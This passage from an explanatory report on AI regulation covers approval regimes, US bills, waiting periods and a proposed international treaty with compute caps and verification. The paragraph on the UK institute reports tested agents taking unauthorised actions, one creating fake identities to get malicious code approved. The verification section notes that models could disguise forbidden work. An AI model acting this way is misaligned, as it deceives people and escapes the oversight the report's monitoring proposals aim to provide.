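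The regulator publishes a list of the services it has accepted, 302 by the end of 2024, but not the applications it has rejected or sent back, so outsiders know little about refusals. Local officials have shut down some services that hadn't filed. The best-known delay involves Apple. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator was holding up AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If the report is right, it supports the fear that governments will use their power over models for other purposes.

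The number of accepted services shows that requiring approval before release needn't halt an AI industry. It isn't evidence of whether approval prevents catastrophes, because the assessment wasn't designed to look for the abilities that could cause one.

### What Britain can compel

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to stop a model, although it has some of the best testers in any government. It is part of a government department, and developers give it access under voluntary agreements. It can't demand an unreleased model, make a developer answer questions or delay a launch. If a company ignored a bad test result, the institute could advise ministers and publish whatever its agreement with the company allowed.

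Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and can ask a court to block a service that seriously breaks it. The Act deals with illegal content and the protection of children, and it covers only certain kinds of chatbot. A model's ability to attack a power grid wouldn't be grounds for blocking it.

The institute can stop its own tests. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that agents the institute was testing took 19 unauthorised actions during cyber evaluations in July 2026. The most serious came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which created fake identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. It could act that quickly because the agents were running on its own systems. If they had been running at Anthropic,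 it could only have asked the company to stop them.

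## Proposals for government approval before training or release

Under approval regulation, a company may not make or sell a product until an authority approves it. Most countries regulate drugs and airliners this way. China's filing system comes close to this for public AI services, while the EU and the American states let a developer release a model unless somebody intervenes. Several American proposals would give the federal government more power over models, but only some would make a developer wait for permission.

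### Six steps to a yes

Suppose a country required approval for Larch, the imaginary model from earlier.

1. Application. The developer tells the agency what it plans to train or release, who will use it and what safeguards it will have.
2. Evidence. The developer pays for the tests the agency requires. If it is asking to train Larch, there is no model to test yet, so the evidence consists of forecasts, results from the previous model and proof that thieves couldn't steal the weights.
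3. Review. The agency's specialists look for gaps, repeat the most important tests and ask for more evidence.
4. Decision. The agency approves Larch, refuses it or approves it with conditions, such as allowing only hospitals' and banks' security teams to use it at first.
5. Monitoring. The developer reports incidents, and inspectors check that it has kept to the conditions.
6. Revocation. If Larch breaks into a real hospital network, the agency withdraws its approval.

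The last step works only if the developer can still switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep a way to do this, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. The next month she received an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide in the United States. Thalidomide was a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, where some women took it for morning sickness. Under American law, Merrell could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA didn't object.

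Kelsey thought the safety studies were inadequate and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which stopped the review deadline from running. When Merrell sent more material, she found that incomplete too. The company contacted the FDA about 50 times, often to complain about her. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. She asked Merrell about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy, which Merrell didn't have. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

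Kelsey could protect people from thalidomide without proving that it was dangerous, because Merrell had to supply the evidence. When she first objected, she did not know that the drug caused birth defects. But the law also set her a deadline, and a more compliant official could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing.

Her veto also covered only sales. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA later identified 17 affected American children, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. In October 1962 Congress addressed both weaknesses by requiring companies to get the FDA's actual approval and giving the agency much more control over trials before sale. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents of those trials are internal use and early access for trusted customers.

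### The models nobody submits

Companies rarely apply for approval they don't expect to get. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and in most cases the company gave up before asking the FDA to approve them.

Suppose approval of a model is worth $10 billion to its developer. Preparing the application costs $1 billion, and a rejection costs another $2 billion in lost time and reputation. If *q* is the chance of approval, applying is worthwhile when 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 1, which means *q* must be above 25%.

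In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Suppose developers know when their models are dangerous and don't apply, because they would have only a 20% chance of approval. The agency then reviews the other 900 models and wrongly rejects 90 of them. Critics who judged it only by its rejections would conclude that it did only harm, even though it kept all 100 dangerous models off the market.

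If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, each would have a 60% chance of approval. Developers would then find it worthwhile to submit all 100, and 60 would reach the public. So a weaker test misses a larger share of the dangerous models submitted and also encourages developers to submit more of them.

This deterrent depends on developers knowing which of their models are dangerous, and often they don't. It can also backfire if the law covers only release, because the prospect of rejection may lead companies to keep their riskiest models for internal use. A company that abandons a drug usually stops giving it to people, but a company that decides not to submit Larch can keep using it to build the next model.

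### How far the comparison with drugs goes

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. The basic case for approval applies to these models too, because the developer knows more than its customers and profits from a sale before the harm appears, and some of the harm is permanent. But Carpenter and Ezell found that a simple copy of the FDA would fit badly in several places.

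A drug has a fixed formula, but a developer can retrain an AI model every few weeks or give it new tools. An agency would have to decide which changes need a new approval. If every change did, developers would put off security fixes, and if almost none did, they could win approval for a weak version and then make it more capable.

Regulators also know much less about the possible harms of AI models than about those of drugs. A drug trial compares the number of heart attacks or deaths among patients who took the drug and similar patients who didn't, but no such trial can measure the risk of countries losing control of an AI system. Some harms can also reach people who never used the model. Several companies may share responsibility, since one trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that governments should learn from other kinds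 of AI regulation and from better tests before relying on approval, which is sensible if there is time.

Speed is another problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months, and by then most frontier models would be obsolete. Drug reviews became faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Frontier developers could easily pay similar fees. A House draft from June 2026 would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, and Anthropic alone brings in that much revenue in about 13 hours.

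### Amodei's aeroplanes and Anthropic's bill

In June 2026 Amodei used aviation as his model for AI regulation, though he said the most powerful systems might one day need to be treated more like nuclear materials. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's detailed proposal, published at the same time, includes no equivalent requirement for AI models.

The proposal in Anthropic (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each company would publish its results and hire at least one independent evaluator to review its risk reports.

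A government agency could then act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if either the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from models "as deployed". The agency could fine the company or stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. The model that caused the alarm might therefore well be on sale before the agency acted, and would stay on sale if the agency did nothing.

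Anthropic listed several ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as requiring the agency to ask a court for every remedy or barring it from acting on its own judgement of the risk. Recent events support the fear of abuse. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had passed no AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it off. Officials evidently don't need a law to put pressure on a company, so a clear law with a right of appeal should reduce that danger.

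But a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October went too far in restraining the government. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the dangers that would count are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger listed in June, had been removed.

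Under the June framework, an official like Kelsey could at least have objected that the required evidence was missing. The October bill would have required her to convince a judge in early 1961 that thalidomide was about to injure more than 50 people, and nobody had the evidence for that then. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", but that is true only of dangers that someone can already demonstrate.

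The bill was also weaker on evaluators. In June Anthropic worried that companies would shop around for lenient ones, and suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning some at random. In October it proposed letting companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

### The five principles and their rivals

On 30 November Amodei asked for much more. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

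- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as before general release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties test and audit the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model can't help to improve its successors during a waiting period.
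- The authorities can stop a model that reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to limits on computing power, and would let a qualified agency set them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he doesn't propose specific numbers for them.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, is less ambitious. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. Unlike Anthropic's bill, it covers development, and the secretary could act first. A new official under the secretary would license the auditors.

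OpenAI published its own framework in June and on 9 September called for mandatory national rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the June text specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specifies measurements, thresholds or assessors. OpenAI would leave most of those specifics to the government. It's reasonable for a company not to choose its own thresholds, but a law that overrode state laws before anyone had set thresholds would leave the public with less protection than it has now.

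The campaign group ControlAI proposed a licensing system in *A Narrow Path* (2024), as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A national regulator would license large training runs, the data centres that carry them out and new uses that greatly extend a model's abilities. Training couldn't start without a licence.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written its rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

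| Proposal | Scope | Burden of proof | Decider | If the agency is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Models above 10²⁵ operations from the richest developers | Developers report the risks, then the agency must find a violation | An agency, perhaps through a court | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Large developers | The government must find an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Work continues |
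| Anthropic's bill, October | The largest developers | The government must show an imminent danger | A federal judge | Release goes ahead |
| Amodei's principles, November | Companies at or near the frontier | Developers must meet safety standards that rise with capability | A qualified agency | Apparently work continues, after any waiting period |
| OpenAI's call, September | Frontier developers | Unclear, though OpenAI put it on developers in November | Unclear | Unclear |
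| ControlAI's licences | Large training runs, data centres and major new uses | Developer | National regulator | Training can't start |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Developer | A new federal department | Models can't be deployed |

Only the last two proposals are clearly approval regulation. Under the first four, a model can go ahead if an overworked agency doesn't act, as a drug could at the FDA before 1962, while under the last two even a good model has to wait. A compromise would require approval only for models that reach a capability threshold, and would give the agency a deadline that it could extend by publishing specific unanswered questions. Most models would then never have to wait, and an official with doubts like Kelsey's could delay a model without proving that it would cause a catastrophe.

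The Sanders–Casar bill has a problem with its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* first defined it as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might have decided that existing models already did that. The version Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That is better, but a company could still find out only after training a model that it had broken the law.

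Another problem with the bill is that its pause would last until the new department was running and had clear rules. A president who opposed the pause could end it early by setting up the department quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could take years to set up the department. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar stresses the bill targets recursive self-improvement. A ban on that alone would be easier to defend than a pause on all advanced development, which would also delay medical research tools that nobody considers dangerous.

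### Slipping under the threshold

Any law that covers only large training runs gives developers a reason to make smaller ones. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If the legal threshold stayed at 10²⁶, developers could then train a dangerous model with about a ninth of the computing power needed for the law to apply.

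A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, uses that threshold. It would require developers to put their largest models through an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them would exempt some models from the law, though the greater need may be to cover more.

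Thresholds based on capability avoid this problem, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law applies, and a developer can escape the law by doing the tests badly. A practical approach is to use both kinds of threshold. A low computing threshold could determine which models need a cheap test, and the test results could determine which need approval.

### Sixty days, ninety days or fourteen

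Amodei proposes a waiting period to address recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training, a model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't be used to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give people time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to Business Today, security and alignment work could begin as soon as the company approved the model for internal use.

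Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period later.

Suppose a company's next model would take 180 days to develop with its existing AI tools, and using its new model would make the work *k* times as fast. If the company must wait *W* days to use the new model, work continues at the old speed until then, and development takes *W* + (180 − *W*)/*k* days in total.

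| Waiting period | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If AI only doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day period adds a week and the 90-day wait adds a month and a half. If research becomes ten times as fast, the 90-day wait makes development take more than five times as long. This is a good design because the rule would cause little delay while AI helps only moderately, but would slow a company much more if self-improvement took off.

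However, the wait only postpones the acceleration, by less than three months in the ten-times case. The first successor takes 99 days, but by then the company is free to use the delayed model. If the next model needs the same amount of work, the company can build it in 18 days. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, is therefore right that the proposal would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically from today's pace. The agency's power to extend the wait matters more than the initial 60 or 90 days.

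The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day trial. He calculates that if control is lost after six more generations of Claude, and no progress happens during any of the waits, Anthropic will have gained humanity 84 days. This overestimates the delay, because research continues during the waits. If each generation followed the table's middle column, six waits would add only 42 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Those who consider that outcome unlikely can see the trial as a way to find out, with little sacrifice, whether such a rule works before Congress imposes it on everyone.

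The exemption for safety work is hard to police. Engineers who use a new model to make its successor follow instructions more reliably are improving the successor's alignment, but they are probably also making it more useful. A company could also split a big improvement into several small ones, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Evaluators with access to the company's computing logs could check what staff used the model for, but the law would need to define which projects count as safety work.

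A legal wait would bind all American developers equally but not Chinese ones, which Amodei believes are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A 45-day wait for each generation of models would use up a six-month lead after four generations if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Amodei proposes combining the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. That could preserve the lead for a time, but if the agency extended the wait to a year, China's agreement would probably be needed.

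### Who writes the rules, and who can write stricter ones

A large developer that helps to write a law may get one that suits it. Westover, who also doubted that auditors would be strict about safety cases, and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that Amodei's scheme would produce "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", according to Common Dreams. If nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, a regulator has good reason to refuse models whose safety is in doubt, and doing so is its job. But officials who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones may be too embarrassed to refuse any.

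Le Pogam has the opposite worry, that leading companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework largely address this concern because they exempt small firms. Regulatory capture is more likely to produce weak rules here, since the law would restrain the companies with the most influence.

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned that the industry would offer a modest federal law that stopped states from passing stricter ones. They compared such a law to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, whereas campaigners had wanted a ban on police use.

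Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at pre-emption, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models and, in exchange, required the largest developers to submit to audits every six months.

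The argument for federal pre-emption is that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies and might conflict. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes banning several kinds of state AI law for three years, replacing them with federal disclosure rules, and leaving ordinary courts to compensate people who are harmed. The argument makes sense for consumer rules, where states have many different ideas. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, because New York has already brought most of its law into line with California's. Mowshowitz similarly could accept pre-emption for content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but not for the regulation of frontier models.

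Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether federal law should override state law. In June it wrote that Congress shouldn't do this without a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and that any override should be narrow. The October bill would have replaced state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, though its power to stop a model was weaker than the framework's. In November Amodei again wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Legislators would be wise to hold Anthropic to the June and November positions.

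### The Congress that meets in January

Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 doesn't make an approval law likely. Every bill described here lapses when the present Congress ends, so the sponsors must reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could still veto one that passed. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". His administration also co-hosted the meeting at which the G20 countries endorsed principles advising against new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast.

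Sanders and Casar asked Democrats to make their bill a top priority if they won. It may get hearings, but it would need many Republican votes to become law. A new version of the FRONTIER Act has better prospects because its sponsors come from both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills. In return, Republicans may demand that federal law pre-empt state law, which Democrats have mostly resisted, so the two sides could easily spend 2027 arguing about that.

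Supporters could attach a compromise to the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December and which presidents are reluctant to veto. The FRONTIER Act gives the official it creates 180 days to write the main rules. On that schedule, the rules would be ready in mid-2028, but Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as early as 2027. Congress could shorten the gap by including a temporary waiting period in the bill itself, starting the day the president signs it.

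## An international halt and how it could be checked

An American law can't stop a laboratory in China, and a company that American regulators refuse might move its work to a country with weaker rules. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone therefore want a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky and Soares would give AI companies no veto over such a plan. Both are closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and four of its researchers have written the most detailed version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of 15 articles, led by the United States and China. The researchers concede that neither government is ready to sign it.

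### What the draft treaty would ban

Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computing power used for training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
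| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

The cap is one-hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. In the middle band, developers would hand over their training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and use only techniques on an approved list.

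The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. American law offers a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret, even when a private citizen works it out. The courts never settled whether that violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

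An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Within 120 days, every member would have to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If one government suspected another of hiding a site, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on both countries' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom other members would offer asylum.

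A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This would also apply to countries that had never joined. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its chip clusters first.

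The draft treaty leaves the condition for resuming more open than the other four parts of a working refusal. It has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the technology carefully. They think this could take decades. Either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to agree that researchers had met the conditions.

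### One laboratory above the cap

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes the same cap of 10²⁴ operations but would let one institution exceed it, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would be the world's only project working on the most advanced AI, and it would operate in a closed facility with an isolated network. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote the paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in 2023.

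Miotti also wants a lower "danger threshold", but he doesn't give a figure. Between the two thresholds, a company could train a model only if it gave regulators positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, nothing would change. Governments would also practise emergency shutdowns, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

Miotti's plan offers a clearer way to end the halt, because MAGIC's researchers could study systems more powerful than any company's. But it depends on MAGIC not building an AI it can't control, which is the risk everyone else is forbidden to take. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so they would leave such a project until the end. If they are right, MAGIC would be the most dangerous laboratory in the world. But their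 own plan would delay AI's benefits by decades for little gain if alignment turns out to be easier than they think.

### How many chips, and for how long

An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ low-precision operations a day. A cluster of *n* such chips therefore reaches the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 11,700/*n* days. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about two years to reach it.

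But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops by two-thirds every year. The table shows how long it would take, if that continued, to train a model as capable as one trained at today's cap.

| H100 chips | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 81 days | 9 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 13 days | 35 hours |
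| 1,000 | 12 days | 31 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours | 21 minutes |

To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty's members would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four, which is almost down to the level at which training needs no approval. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two, and then to a fifth of a chip. That is roughly the power of a top gaming card, and inspectors can't visit everyone who owns one.

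This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, 16 chips would still need about 144 days after four years, instead of nine days. But a single discovery could make these calculations wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

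A secret site could break the cap without building superintelligence. With 1,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the scale at which SB 53 applies. The low cap gives inspectors time to find a violation, but that time steadily shrinks as training requires less compute.

### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can spot the buildings, substations and waste heat, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. For smaller sites, investigators would have to rely on sales records, tip-offs and interviews with people such as the technicians who install the cooling. The supply chain makes tracking chips easier, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around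 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips.

Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years to find the rest, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in their own treaty. Smuggling makes the search harder, and they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One percent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, could reach the cap in 12 days.

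*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools for a halt by how ready the technology is. It identifies no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. Gathering chips into declared sites would take significant effort, and chips that securely report their own location don't yet exist even as working prototypes. The grades cover only technology, so a tool can score well even if no government would agree to it.

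*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what its owner uses it for. Suppose a company declares that it uses its chips only to answer customers' questions, but secretly uses some of the chips to train Larch, the imaginary model from earlier. Inspectors could look for this in several ways.

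They could measure the electricity the chips use and compare it with what the declared work should need. If that work accounts for only 60% of the total, the company has to explain the rest. They could also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check that the answers match. Or they could make Larch's training impractical by having the chips connected with slow cables. With 2025's methods, chips have to exchange far more data during training than when they answer questions, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips answer questions.

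*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. If each worked fully, anyone trying to cheat would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it works | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of its work | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that governments may not trust |
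| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters outside the chip check its power use against the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report cheating | Too few people may know, or they may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
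| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Other countries may not believe the findings |

Governments could start using the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government need two to five more years of development. Even then, factories would have to build new chips or engineers would have to modify the old ones.

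Researchers are working on the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of putting a device on every chip. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher measured the electric current drawn by a newer Nvidia chip, the H200. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or the models themselves, could disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

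Baker and colleagues also take on an easier task than the MIRI treaty requires. Their methods are meant to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's cap. A cheat could therefore exceed the cap many times over with too few chips to count as large-scale in their study.

Negotiators left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban because they couldn't reliably detect them. An AI treaty could likewise begin by covering only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which governments can probably find already. A treaty is more likely to last if governments can check compliance. This limit would leave a serious gap, since a hidden cluster just under it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, but governments could lower the limit as their detection methods improved.

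Checking a halt has already become harder. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A little over a year later, METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. Inspectors would now need to know what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

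### If China cheats

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues largely agree with him about a pause by one country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a deal between the two countries might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Their main disagreement with Amodei is over a halt that China joins and inspectors check.

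Suppose that without a treaty America is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. With a treaty, China has a 20% chance of cheating successfully, and its superintelligence would be just as dangerous. The treaty then cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, but adds an 18% chance that China's government controls a superintelligence. Leaving aside the benefits lost to delay, the treaty is the better choice for anyone who thinks Chinese control would be less than 44% as bad as extinction. If the chance of successful cheating were 50%, that threshold would drop to 11%.

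So a person who fears Chinese dominance has good reason to reject a treaty with weak inspections and to fund research that would make inspections stronger. Amodei's position also depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% instead of 10% would accept the treaty in both cases, even if they thought Chinese control was nearly as bad as extinction.

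### Power and the use of force

The treaty would give two governments a veto over AI training everywhere and have officials track researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, the treaty would create these powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen for decades.

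The use of force is more worrying. Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, whatever the two countries had promised about retaliation. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it couldn't rule against either founding member without that member's consent.

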